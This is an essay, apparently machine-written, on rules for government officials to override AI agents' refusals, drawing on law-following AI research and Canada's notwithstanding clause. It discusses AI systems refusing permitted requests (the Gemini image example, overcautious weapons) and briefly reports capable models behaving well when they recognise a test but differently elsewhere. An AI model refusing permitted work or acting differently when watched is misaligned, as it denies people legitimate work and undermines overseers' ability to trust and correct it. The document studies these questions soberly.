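# Overriding AI Objections in Government: Who May Do It, How Publicly, for How Long and at What Cost

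## AI objections in government and the case for letting officials overrule them

Governments are preparing to hand administrative work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole tasks through a computer with little supervision. Some of that work has legal force. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such agents could start legal proceedings, read tax records and decide who qualifies for benefits. An agent with those powers may also refuse an order that looks unlawful, dangerous or abusive, so the government needs a rule for which officials can overrule it and on what terms.

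In an invented case, a benefits agency runs an agent that works out overpayments and sends debt notices. On a Monday a manager orders it to issue 12,000 notices by the end of the week. The agent prepares them but stops before sending and tells the manager that many would demand money nobody owes. It explains that the agency estimated each person's income by spreading a yearly figure evenly, but the statute counts what the person earned in each fortnight. The manager thinks the agent has misread the statute. The minister has already promised the savings in the budget.

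No country appears to have a formal procedure for overriding AI objections in government. The most developed model comes from constitutional law, and drafters can apply it only by analogy.

### What counts as an AI objection

An AI objection is a reasoned refusal or halt by an AI system in government use, addressed to the officials who gave the order. An override is a formal decision to carry out the order despite the objection. To a manager who has ordered notices sent, several other events look much like an objection, because the notices don't go out in those cases either.

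A malfunction is different from an objection. If the mail gateway is down, the agency needs an engineer rather than a minister's signature. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) distinguish deliberate refusals from breakdowns. A breakdown may also call for an explanation, but a machine refuses responsibly only if it has considered the order and can justify turning it down. For someone drafting override rules, the safer test is whether the system gave a reason, however poor. If the reason had to be a good one, officials could label any inconvenient objection a malfunction and skip the override procedure.

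A request for clarification is milder than an objection. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) uses the example of a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic, and sets out five steps for a machine that might do the same. The machine holds standing goals (such as keeping the handler safe), interprets the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against the goals, and mediates if they conflict. Mediation can mean asking a question, proposing another route or, at the extreme, overriding the command. An agent that asks whether the batch should include people with a pending appeal has not taken a position against the order, because it will proceed on either answer.

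A system may also refuse a task because the vendor's contract forbids that use and the vendor has configured the system to match. This limit reflects what the company agreed to sell, so the remedy is to renegotiate or buy elsewhere. A government can also use the contract to remove such limits, by insisting on terms that ban refusals altogether. It is harder to choose the right remedy when a system gives a legal reason for what is really company policy, which is another reason to require it to cite the legal provision it relies on.

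### From order to execution or halt

In Slavkovik and colleagues' account, a machine that receives a request checks first whether the task is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it would breach a legal, ethical or social norm, and last whether doing it now would be efficient given its other responsibilities. The machine can be unable to explain a failure of feasibility, because it may simply try the task and not succeed. The other checks should yield grounds that a person can dispute. The machine then accepts the request, or refuses and gives its grounds. If the person overrides the refusal, the machine deliberates again.

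The machine therefore has to justify its refusal, and the person has to prove their authority and agree to take on liability. When the machine refuses because of a norm, Slavkovik and colleagues want something closer to an argument between the two, with conditions for when it ends.

The debt notices pass the feasibility check and raise no physical danger, but they fail the norm check. The manager can withdraw the order, amend it, or answer the objection. If she amends it by having the agency recalculate from payslips, the cycle starts again. If she answers the objection, perhaps by supplying a recent regulation that permits averaging and that the agent never had, the agent may drop it and no override is needed. A good procedure probably gives officials the chance to answer before any override, since this resolves honest mistakes with little effort. If the agent maintains its objection and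 the officials still want the notices sent, the batch is held unless they override the objection.

This cycle assumes one user and one machine, so it fits poorly when the user is a state. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a person force a machine to violate a norm only if that person understands that a violation will occur and assumes liability for it. With a household robot, the same person gives the order, overrides the objection and pays for any harm. In the agency, a manager gives the order, a minister may override the objection, the recipients suffer if the override was wrong, and any compensation comes from the treasury. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law often shields officials from personal liability or has the government cover their damages. A minister who accepts liability may therefore be risking very little.

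A public rule would also have to limit the second round of deliberation to narrow questions, such as whether the override is authentic and comes from someone entitled to make it. Otherwise, the agent could object to the override on the same grounds as before, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

Having the machine check every order would be slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch alternatives. The machine could refuse orders that involve a fixed list of contexts, tasks or users, run the full set of checks only when an order crosses a threshold, or learn which patterns to look for by sampling the orders it receives. A benefits agency might trigger the checks whenever an order would change how it calculates debts. Whoever sets the trigger decides which orders the machine can object to, and this power is easier to overlook than the power to override.

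### The two errors

An objection can be sound or mistaken, and officials can override it or let it stand.

| | The objection is sound | The objection is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Officials override | Wrongful override | A legitimate order goes ahead |
| The objection stands | A bad order stops | Wrongly sustained objection |

If officials wrongly override the debt objection, thousands of people receive demands for money they do not owe. Wrongly letting the objection stand blocks the recovery of real debts, possibly everywhere at once if every office runs the same system.

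The stakes can be much higher with autonomous weapons, an example O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) give in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A system with loose targeting standards harms civilians, while an overcautious one may refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who depend on it.

A little arithmetic shows what the official is really deciding. Let p be the probability that the objection is sound, H the harm if a bad order goes ahead, and L the loss if a good order stays blocked. Overriding has an expected cost of pH. Letting the objection stand has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Overriding is the better choice only when

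p < L / (H + L).

If the harm from wrongful notices (H) would be nine times the harm from a mistaken halt (L), the official should override the agent only when she thinks the chance that it is right is below one in ten. That chance and both harms can change. L tends to grow as the halt continues, and H shrinks if the agency can find and repay everyone it wronged.

The person making these estimates is often the one whose order the agent stopped, so she has reasons to rate p and H low. There is also little solid evidence to correct her. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. That is fast progress, but exam grades don't measure how often an agent misapplies one agency's debt rules.

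Rules on overriding can reduce one kind of error in the table only by increasing the other. If overrides are harder, officials will wrongly override fewer objections but leave more mistaken ones in place. Reducing both errors requires better objections or better judgement about them. No override rule addresses cases where an agent should have objected but didn't.

### Should an objection bind anyone?

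The simplest position is that officials should not have to defer to an AI agent's objections. Voters choose legislators and, directly or indirectly, the head of the government, and ministers answer for their agencies, but nobody in that chain chose the agent's reading of the benefits statute. Its dispositions come from a company. O'Keefe and colleagues reject this position but supply some of the best support for it. In early 2024, after Google had tuned its Gemini image generator for diversity, the system refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races, and critics saw a developer's politics overriding users' lawful requests. If a minister must defer to such a system, its supplier gains a share of public power.

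Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that legal theory and doctrine base the legitimacy of legal institutions partly on their human origins, and an AI objection has no such origin. Slavkovik and colleagues argue from engineering that if machines are tools that extend a person's will, a person should be able to require one to break a norm, provided the two conditions about understanding and liability hold. On this view, the manager reads the objection as she would a memo. If she disagrees, she sends the notices and answers for it afterwards to courts, parliament and voters.

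This argument is strong against giving an AI the final say, but much weaker against giving its objection any effect. The voters' representatives also wrote the benefits statute, so an official who orders a breach of it can hardly claim the voters' mandate. Nobody elected the human clerks who might have balked at the same order, either. The rest of the position depends on officials actually answering for their orders afterwards.

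In their proposal for law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should be loyal to the people who direct them only within the bounds of the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders from anyone, and it also refuses to carry out legal orders by illegal means. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their principal more harm than good.

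Their best example is set in a prison. A warden forges a doctor's note so that a prisoner goes without medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The state itself is immune from suit in this example, but the prisoner can sue the warden personally under a federal civil rights statute. The state will probably cover the warden's damages, so the prisoner is likely to receive money. If an AI agent does the same thing in the warden's place, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not a "person" under the statute, and there are no damages for the state to cover. The prisoner has no claim against the medical staff either, because they were deceived. Replacing the warden with an AI agent therefore removes every route to compensation, and with it a deterrent to misconduct.

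The argument also applies on a larger scale. Someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A workforce of AI agents loyal to that person would remove this check. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed otherwise, before giving them public power. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. Their agreement may count for slightly less because they had gathered to discuss law-following AI, but critics of the proposal also attended and mostly objected to other points.

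O'Keefe and colleagues answer the worry about unelected values by arguing that law is a republic's most legitimate source of constraints. Legislatures enact it, courts review it, and established procedures settle its meaning, while a developer's ethics has no such backing. The agency's agent relied on a statute, which gives it a stronger claim to legitimacy than Gemini has.

Despite the proposal's name, O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk. They leave open how an agent should work out what the law requires. It could predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether an agent that rejects the US president's reading of the law would intrude on his authority to interpret it for the executive branch.

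Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent that follows the letter of the law may defeat its purpose, while an agent that follows the spirit has to judge purposes, which brings back the contested values that the proposal was meant to avoid. The paper adds that developers cannot reliably guarantee compliance, since capable models have behaved well when they recognised a test and differently elsewhere. That problem weakens every scheme that relies on AI objections, including those with overrides. The dilemma about letter and spirit applies to the benefits agency, where the manager and the agent both claim to be following the statute, and telling the agent to obey the law does not settle which of them has read it correctly.

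### Binding until overridden

Under the remaining position, the AI's objection takes effect, but an official can overrule it. The notices stay unsent unless an authorised official formally decides, under her own name, to send them. She can do this every time the AI objects.

This arrangement borrows from weak-form review, in which a court or other reviewer can object to a decision but elected institutions can have the last word. Under strong-form review, as in the United States, a court's reading of the constitution binds the other branches. Tushnet (2019), in *Weak-Form Review*, recalls that he and Stephen Gardbaum noticed the weaker type about two decades earlier, starting from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and from Peter Hogg and Alison Bushell Thornton's account of it as a dialogue between legislatures and courts. According to the description of a book by Tushnet, the legislature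 and executive may reject a court's ruling as long as they do so publicly.

Weak-form systems differ in whether the statute or the court's ruling stands when politicians do nothing. The chapter *Rights as the Domain of Weak-Form Review* mentions two devices. In Britain, a court may have power only to declare a statute incompatible with rights, and the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it. In Canada, the court can strike the law down, and its ruling stands unless the legislature invokes section 33 of the Charter, the "notwithstanding" clause, which lets a law operate despite certain Charter rights for renewable terms of up to five years. An AI objection that binds until overridden follows the Canadian default. Under a British version, the agent would send the notices and publish its disagreement, which is easier on the agency but doesn't help the people who receive them that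 week.

An override preserves each side's best point. Officials keep the final say, as the democratic argument demands, but they can't overrule an objection through inattention or by privately pressuring a subordinate. This restores some of the friction that O'Keefe and colleagues value in human staff. An override also allows mistaken objections to be corrected, which is impossible if the agent's refusal is final. Even so, there may be some refusals that no one should be able to override. Slavkovik and colleagues, for example, would not let a user force a machine to endanger bystanders.

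An override need not be a licence to break the law, though a defender of law-following AI could fairly object that it looks like one. An official's signature makes the agent send the notices, but the debts do not become lawful as a result, and recipients can still challenge them in court. A legislature, however, can remove the ground of the objection by amending the statute, unless that ground is constitutional.

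The analogy with courts is loose in other respects. Judges hold public office and hear both sides before they rule, whereas the agent is a product that the government bought and can replace. The agent may also raise more objections in a week than a constitutional court hears cases in a year. Weak-form review is unstable even among humans. If politicians override routinely, it becomes ordinary legislative supremacy, and if they never dare to, it becomes strong-form review. An agency could drift either way, with managers approving every override or always deferring to the agent, and much depends on the terms of the override.

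Those terms involve four choices. The first is who may override. The manager knows the file but gave the order, the minister answers to parliament but wants the savings, and the legislature has the best democratic claim but the least time. The second is how public the override should be. A notice with reasons lets recipients and journalists contest the decision, while an entry in an internal log mostly helps an auditor years later. The third is whether the override covers only this batch or every batch the agency calculates the same way, and when somebody has to review it. The fourth is cost, meaning what officials must do or risk to override, from writing an explanation to winning a vote by a larger majority. If overriding is too easy, the manager can clear 12,000 notices with one click, but if it is too hard, an objection based on a misread regulation can hold up legitimate debts for months.

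## How Canada's section 33 override works and how it has been used

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter settles all four choices in five short subsections. Only a legislature may use the override, and it must do so openly in a statute. The override lasts at most five years at a time and formally requires one ordinary majority vote. Canadian legislatures have held this power since 1982, so there is a long record of how politicians use it.

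### The five subsections

Section 33(1) lets the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature declare in a statute that the statute, or a single provision of it, operates despite certain Charter rights. The declaration must be express, and courts will not infer one even from a law that obviously conflicts with a right, so legislators cannot make one by accident or without leaving a public trace. It can be as short as one sentence, as in a 2023 Saskatchewan law that barred school staff from using a new gender-related name or gender identity for a pupil under 16 without a parent's consent. The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan (Minister of Education) v UR Pride Centre* (2025) reproduces that sentence, which names sections 2, 7 and 15 of the Charter.

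Section 33 lets a legislature override section 2 and sections 7 to 15 of the Charter. Section 2 protects freedoms such as religion, expression and association. Sections 7 to 14 contain the legal rights, including liberty, security of the person and protection against unreasonable searches, and section 15 guarantees equality. A legislature cannot override democratic, mobility or language rights. Section 33 also doesn't list section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women, though judges disagree about how much protection that omission gives. Because section 33 identifies rights by section number, a legislature can know whether an override is available without judging how serious the infringement is.

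Normally a government can defend a limit on a right as reasonable in a free and democratic society, and if that defence fails, the law has no force to the extent that it conflicts with the Charter. Under subsection (2), a law covered by an override operates as if the named rights were not there. Rights that the legislature could have named but didn't still apply in full. Saskatchewan had left out section 12, which forbids cruel and unusual treatment or punishment, so UR Pride, the group challenging the province's law, added a section 12 claim. The Court of Appeal allowed it to argue on that ground that the law has no force. Other legislatures have prevented such claims by naming every right that section 33 lets them override, as Quebec did in 2019 and Alberta did twice in 2025.

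Under the last three subsections, a declaration expires after five years, or sooner if the legislature chooses an earlier date. The legislature may then re-enact it for up to five years each time. Five years is the longest a legislature can normally sit before an election, so voters get a chance to replace the people who made the override before anyone can renew it. When a declaration expires, the law itself remains in force, but courts can test it against the Charter again.

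A legislature can invoke section 33 by an ordinary majority, although Bill S-218, now before the Senate, would restrict the federal Parliament's use of the clause. The legislature doesn't have to give reasons, show that there is an emergency or wait for a court to find that the law infringes a right. A premier whose party holds most of the seats can therefore act quickly. Saskatchewan's override, for example, came into force 22 days after a judge suspended the ministry policy that it replaced.

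### The bargain of 1981

Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wanted a bill of rights in the constitution, but several provincial premiers objected that it would move power from elected politicians to judges. Alberta Premier Peter Lougheed proposed an override like the one in his province's bill of rights. Trudeau saw no need for it, but according to The Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026), provinces such as Alberta and Saskatchewan wanted a way out if they disagreed with a court.

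The compromise took shape in 1981, when constitutional talks in Ottawa were close to failure. Jean Chrétien, the federal justice minister, met two provincial ministers in a kitchen at the conference centre, and they sketched a deal that combined the override with a formula for amending the constitution. Overnight, they and others won over all the premiers except René Lévesque of Quebec. They had left him out of the talks that night, and he refused to sign. Chrétien later said that without the clause Canada would probably have had no Charter.

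Section 33 may be so bare because the negotiators needed a text that both sides could accept that week. The negotiations also produced a constitution that Quebec, the province that would use the clause most, had never agreed to.

The negotiators seem to have expected a court to rule first and the legislature to respond. Chief Justice Richard Wagner described the same sequence in 2026, writing that the framers wanted legislatures to be able to preserve "laws found by the courts to be inconsistent with rights and freedoms" (quoted in Western Standard's *Senator pushes ahead with bill to restrict notwithstanding clause*). Section 33 does not, however, require a legislature to wait for a court ruling. An override of an AI objection would normally follow a similar sequence, with the objection coming first.

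Alan Borovoy, general counsel to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, answered early fears of abuse by arguing that political difficulty was a reasonable safeguard. A government that announces it is overriding rights gives its opponents grounds to attack it, so it will do this rarely and only for something it badly wants. The argument assumes that voters will notice the override, dislike it, and punish the government in large enough numbers. If they do, a drafter can keep the formal requirements light and rely on publicity, but if they don't, section 33 has very little else to restrain its use.

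### Ford v. Quebec and the blanket override

Quebec tested the requirement of an express declaration almost immediately. In 1982 its legislature, the National Assembly, passed an act that added an override to every existing provincial statute, and until 1985 it put the same words into every new one. Legislators could not have weighed each right against each statute. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless accepted this omnibus method in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), a case about a law requiring commercial signs to be in French only. The Court held that the legislature had to meet only requirements of form, not substance.

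After *Ford*, a legislature has to announce that it is overriding rights, but it need not consider which rights a given law affects or why. An AI override rule that worked the same way would let a minister sign one document covering every objection the benefits agency's agent might ever raise. That would be a blanket override, and also an advance override for objections not yet raised. The signature would be public, but the recipients of the 12,000 debt notices would learn nothing from it about income averaging.

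The argument for the *Ford* rule is that courts are badly placed to assess a legislature's reasons. If judges could reject an override because they found the explanation inadequate, they would regain the last word that the clause was meant to give to politicians. This concern would matter less when a minister overrides an AI objection, because courts already review ministers' decisions in many other contexts.

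### The judgment of 27 November 2026

The Supreme Court returned to these questions in a case about Bill 21, a 2019 Quebec law that forbids teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other public employees to wear religious symbols at work. The law also requires certain officials to keep their faces uncovered. From the start, the National Assembly included an override of every Charter right that section 33 allows it to override, and it renewed the override in 2024. It also used the equivalent clause in Quebec's human rights charter. Teachers, religious groups, civil liberties groups and a school board challenged the law.

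In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21 in four sets of reasons. The account of the votes below comes from *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Torys.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec meet the formal requirements for an override? | All seven | None |
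| Does section 33 have unwritten limits of substance? | Karakatsanis, Kasirer, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe (Martin did not decide) |
| Does section 28, on equality of the sexes, defeat this override? | Karakatsanis, Martin, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Kasirer |
| May a court declare an infringement despite a valid override? | Karakatsanis, Kasirer, Martin, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe |
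| Should the Court issue such a declaration in this case? | Karakatsanis, Kasirer, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Martin |
| Does the uncovered-face rule breach section 3 when applied to members of the National Assembly? | All seven | None |

Torys reports that the entire Court held that Quebec had validly invoked the override. In a plain-language summary, Supreme Court of Canada staff attribute that conclusion to only six judges, leaving out Justice Martin. She probably agreed that Quebec had met the formal requirements but left open whether there were any others. Either way, no judge held that Quebec had used section 33 improperly. The Canadian Press reports that the Court also confirmed that a legislature may use the override before any court has ruled and may override several rights at once.

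The judges split evenly on whether use of the clause has any limits beyond its formal requirements. Wagner, Côté and Rowe read *Ford* as settling that there are none. Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin held that a legislature could not, for example, use the clause to impair a right permanently or extinguish it. Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a commentary from a Canadian public law blog, counts a narrow majority against such limits. If Martin left the question open, as Torys says, neither side had a majority and a later court could still adopt limits. Such limits might not restrain legislatures much in practice, because the three judges who favoured them still found Quebec's use of the clause valid, seven years after the first declaration and after it had been renewed.

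The dispute over section 28 shows that wording that seems to limit an override may not do so in court. Four judges treated the section as a guide to interpreting other rights, with no power of its own to defeat section 33, even though its opening words, "Notwithstanding anything in this Charter", appear to override section 33. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, finds this hard to reconcile with the drafting history. An earlier draft of section 28 made an exception for section 33, and the matching draft of section 33 let legislatures override section 28 in some sex discrimination cases. Feminist organisations lobbied against these words and the drafters removed them. Wagner accepted this history but saw no sign that the campaigners wanted to rank sex discrimination above other kinds.

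Macfarlane's reading of the text is more convincing, since it is difficult to see why anyone would delete those exceptions if they made no difference. But his side lost by one vote, 44 years after the Charter took effect. Anyone who wants to protect some AI objections from override would do well to list them in the override clause itself, because a separate guarantee elsewhere in the rules could lead to the same dispute.

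The judges were unanimous on section 3, which protects the right to vote and to serve in a legislature and which section 33 cannot override. They held that an elected member must be able to do the job, so Quebec could not make legislators uncover their faces. Ontario had already lost under section 3 over its limits on third-party election advertising. After a judge struck the limits down in June 2021 for breaching freedom of expression, the province re-enacted them using section 33. The Court of Appeal for Ontario then struck them down under section 3, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in 2025.

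### Whether a court can still object after an override

If an override keeps a law in operation, a court might still be able to declare that the law infringes a right. The declaration would leave the law in force but put the judges' view on the record.

On 22 August 2023, Saskatchewan's education ministry adopted a policy on pupils' names and pronouns. UR Pride sued nine days later, and on 28 September a judge suspended the policy until the case was over. The legislature then passed a statute that contained much the same rule and invoked the override, and the government revoked the policy. UR Pride accepted that a court could no longer strike down the new rule under section 7 or 15, but asked the court to declare that the rule limited pupils' rights under those sections.

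The government argued that the override made those rights inapplicable to the law, so the law could not be inconsistent with them and a court could decide only whether the legislature had followed the required form. The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan rejected the argument by four votes to one. Chief Justice Leurer wrote for the majority that an override suspends the rule that makes an inconsistent law invalid, but does not establish that the law respects the right. The judges left the lower court to decide whether to make a declaration, and took no position on whether the law limited anyone's rights.

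Four judges of the Supreme Court took a similar view in the Bill 21 case. Wagner, Côté and Rowe disagreed because they thought such declarations would draw courts into abstract, advisory rulings. Although the four were a majority, the Court issued no declaration. Three of them would have made one, but Martin thought it unnecessary because she would have struck down the main restrictions under section 28. She said she would have made a declaration only if that ground had failed.

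Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the Court decided the point. The formal disposition records the three judges who would have made a declaration as dissenting in part. Martin did not need to answer the question, and Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin would also have struck down the restrictions on other grounds. Hartery concludes that only Kasirer directly faced the question, because he alone both upheld the law and wanted to declare that it infringed rights.

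Mach (2026), however, reports in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that the Court settled the matter. The Court's staff also list the power to make declarations among its conclusions, but this is weak evidence because staff summaries are not part of the judges' reasons. Hartery's doubt seems technically justified, though a lower court would probably be reluctant to ignore the stated view of four Supreme Court judges.

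Nine Supreme Court judges will hear the Saskatchewan appeal over two days in March 2027. Justice Martin left the Court at the end of November 2026. If the other six judges keep to their positions, they will split three to three, and the side that wins over two of the remaining three will prevail. Until the Court decides, it is safer to treat the power as likely but unconfirmed.

The Saskatchewan reasoning applies well to AI objections. The case for letting a court say that the objection was sound is even stronger when the objection comes from an AI, because section 33 gives a law legal effect, whereas a minister's signature does not make the debts lawful.

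### Political difficulty as a safeguard

Quebec's first use of section 33 is evidence against Borovoy's argument. The government that put the override into every statute had refused to sign the constitutional deal, so defying the Charter probably did it little harm with its own supporters. The practice ended in 1985, after the Quebec Liberals won an election, but it is hard to say whether the override affected that result. The Liberals then invoked the clause themselves, mostly in laws on pensions and schooling, and some of these overrides have been renewed repeatedly for decades. Pension rules rarely get much news coverage, so an override can be fully public in the legal sense without many people noticing it.

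Elsewhere, the record from 1982 to 2018 seems to support him much better. The federal Parliament has never used the clause. In 1998 Alberta introduced a bill that would have used it to limit lawsuits by people whom the province had forcibly sterilised, but abandoned the bill after widespread opposition. That year Premier Ralph Klein also resisted calls to invoke the clause after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vriend v Alberta*. In a 2006 election debate, Prime Minister Paul Martin promised to remove the federal government's power to use it.

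Quebec's language law of 1988 had helped create this reluctance. After the ruling in *Ford*, the National Assembly overrode freedom of expression to keep restrictions on commercial signs in languages other than French. The decision damaged the clause's reputation in the rest of the country. In 1993, after criticism from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, Quebec rewrote the law to comply with the Court's ruling and dropped the override. Publicity and the expiry date together seem to have brought about this change, although it took five years.

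Long disuse of the override is weaker evidence than it appears, because a legislature has no reason to override if courts uphold its laws, and Canadian courts often accept a limit on a right as justified. Some overrides passed or prepared before appeals were decided also proved unnecessary. Saskatchewan used one in 1986 to order striking government workers back to work, because the province's highest court had found a similar law unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court later upheld that law. In 2018 Saskatchewan passed an override to keep funding non-Catholic pupils at Catholic schools but never brought it into force, and two years later an appeal court reversed the ruling that had prompted it. Ontario prepared one in September 2018 after a judge blocked its plan to shrink Toronto's city council. It dropped the bill when an appeal court suspended the judge's ruling, nine days after that ruling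 was made.

In all three cases, higher courts eventually decided that the government had been right about the Charter. Appeals corrected the mistaken objections, in Ontario before the legislature had voted. Appeals should also correct mistaken AI objections in a benefits agency. If officials can get a second opinion within days, they will have less reason to ask for an override, and the remaining overrides will more often involve a real conflict.

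Since 2018, provinces have used the clause much more, often before any court has ruled. Quebec did so for Bill 21 in 2019 and for its French-language law in 2022. Acting in advance probably makes the override less politically damaging. Opponents can say that a law violates rights, but they cannot cite a court judgment against it, and the government can present the override as a way to avoid needless litigation. New Brunswick's education minister argued in 2019 that a compulsory vaccination bill needed the clause because a well-financed lobby would otherwise tie it up in court. The legislature removed the override in June 2020 and then defeated the bill in a free vote, in which members did not have to follow their party.

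The best evidence for Borovoy comes from Ontario. On 3 November 2022 the province imposed a contract on education workers and banned them from striking. It used the override to block any challenge based on freedom of association. The workers struck anyway, other unions threatened to join them, and the public backlash was heavy. Eleven days after the law took effect, the government repealed it and deemed it never to have been in force. In return, the union ended the strike and went back to bargaining.

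Three years later, in October 2025, Alberta used the clause to order some 51,000 striking teachers back to work and, unlike Ontario, did not retreat. In December it invoked the clause again to protect its laws on transgender youth. The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports that these laws bar transgender girls from female sports and restrict hormone therapy for people under 16. The two provinces' labour laws needed the same formal steps, so the different outcomes must have come from the politics around them. In Ontario, the people whose rights were at stake could close schools and draw in other unions, but a drafter cannot count on such resistance.

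Bill 21 is a harder case for Borovoy because many voters like the law. Quebecers re-elected the government that passed it, as Double Aspect notes with dismay. Weeks before the 2026 judgment, they elected the Parti Québécois, which has promised to extend restrictions on religion in public institutions. The law burdens a minority, most visibly Muslim women who wear headscarves, and that minority is too small to vote a government out. An override can therefore win votes even when it is well known and hotly debated.

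Defenders of section 33 can reply that this is democracy working as intended, since voters knew what the National Assembly had done and approved of it. Wagner, quoted in Western Standard, says the framers saw the clause as a way to protect the democratic character of the constitution. This is a reasonable defence of giving legislatures the final say. But defenders who make it have to give up Borovoy's claim that political difficulty protects Charter rights, because people need those rights most when they are unpopular.

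Declarations by courts might restore some of the political risk of using the override. Karakatsanis, quoted by Mach, wrote that they can "promote democratic accountability by informing citizens" of what their representatives have overridden. Macfarlane hopes they will discourage provinces from using the override recklessly. But no one has yet shown that a declaration changes votes, and in Quebec the restrictions were popular even though critics had said for years that they violated religious freedom. A declaration seems more likely to matter where voters are undecided or have not heard about the override.

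Challengers bear a much heavier burden than legislators do. The chair of the English Montreal School Board told CityNews (*Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law*, 2026) that its challenge took seven years and cost upwards of $1 million. He called the judgment "the end of the legal road" and said the board would now turn to elections and lobbying before the renewal due in 2029. Unlike a school board, people who receive wrongful debt notices usually can't afford such a campaign, and unlike Ontario's education workers, they have no union to call a strike. Many would not know that an AI system had objected to the notices before the minister approved them.

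## Deciding which AI objections can be overridden

A drafter has to decide which AI objections officials can override before choosing who may override them. Section 33 lists the Charter rights that a legislature can set aside. No such list exists for AI objections, because an agent may object for any reason it can put into words. The practical way to sort objections is by ground, meaning the reason the agent gives for stopping.

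### Grounds of objection

The benefits agency's agent could stop a batch of debt notices on at least five grounds. It might report a factual error, such as the agency matching 300 people to the wrong employer. It might object that the notices are illegal, as it did over income averaging. It might warn of danger to third parties, because notices for shared debts print both debtors' addresses and some debtors are hiding from a violent former partner. It might object on ethical grounds to sending lawful, accurate notices to poor families in the week before Christmas. Or it might see a threat to elections, if the manager wants the notices to state falsely that debtors can't vote until they pay, or to the override procedure, if the manager wants the agent to delete its record of an earlier objection.

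When an AI agent objects on factual grounds, such as where 300 people worked, the sensible response is to check the records, because a minister's signature cannot change the facts. If the agent and the officials still disagree after the check, somebody has to decide which account to act on, and an override is a reasonable way to do that.

Overrides are easiest to justify for ethical objections, since a minister has a better claim than the agent's developer to decide for the public. This is a problem when the law itself is unjust. Hernandez Delgado points out that laws can reflect the biases of dominant groups, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that authoritarian governments could use law-following AI for repression. If a legislature legalises an abuse, the agent may have only an ethical objection left, and an official can override it. But making ethical objections final would let a company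 decide which laws are too unjust to carry out, and there is little reason to expect it to choose well.

### A table written for one user and one robot

Slavkovik and colleagues made a table of the refusals that a machine's user should be able to override. The version below adds examples from elsewhere in their paper.

| Ground of refusal | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | A household robot's battery is empty | No |
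| Unsafe for the user | A medical robot rejects a risky approach that the surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | A robot taxi would damage itself by driving off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical or antisocial | An assistant refuses to send phishing emails | Yes |
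| Illegal | A robot taxi refuses an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Inefficient | A cleaning robot leaves a spill for the robot scheduled to clean it | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues think people should be able to accept risks to themselves. Workers near an industrial robot have not agreed to the danger and cannot override the robot, so the operator is not entitled to accept the danger for them. The row on illegality reflects the argument that machines are their users' tools.

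One of their examples fits this scheme poorly, because the surgeon gives the order but the patient bears the risk. This is normal in government, where the managers and ministers who give the orders won't receive the debt notices. Almost everyone a public agency acts on is a third party, so a ban on overriding objections about danger to third parties could cover most of its work. If danger included financial loss and distress, no one could override the agent's objection to any debt notice.

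Limiting the ban to physical danger would still forbid too much. The law allows police officers to arrest people by force and health officials to quarantine them, in both cases without the person's consent. A public rule should therefore depart from the table in two places. Officials should be able to override a warning of danger to third parties where the law permits them to impose that danger. It should be harder for officials than for a taxi passenger to override an objection that an action is illegal.

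The table's answer for the same act also depends on how the machine describes it. The assistant in the example refuses to send phishing emails because that would be immoral, and a user can override the refusal. But the emails would also harm strangers who never agreed to the risk, which is the reason for protecting the factory workers. Slavkovik and colleagues seem to protect bystanders only from physical danger. An agency that handles money and personal data would need to define harm more carefully.

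### Whether officials can override an objection of illegality

O'Keefe and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of illegality. They draw on the American law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent must obey only lawful instructions and is still liable for an unlawful act done under orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though O'Keefe and colleagues note that the extent of that right is unclear.

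This reasoning supports a strict rule that an official who cannot change the law should never override an AI's objection that an action is illegal. A minister who wants to collect debts that the benefits statute doesn't recognise would have to ask the legislature to amend the statute.

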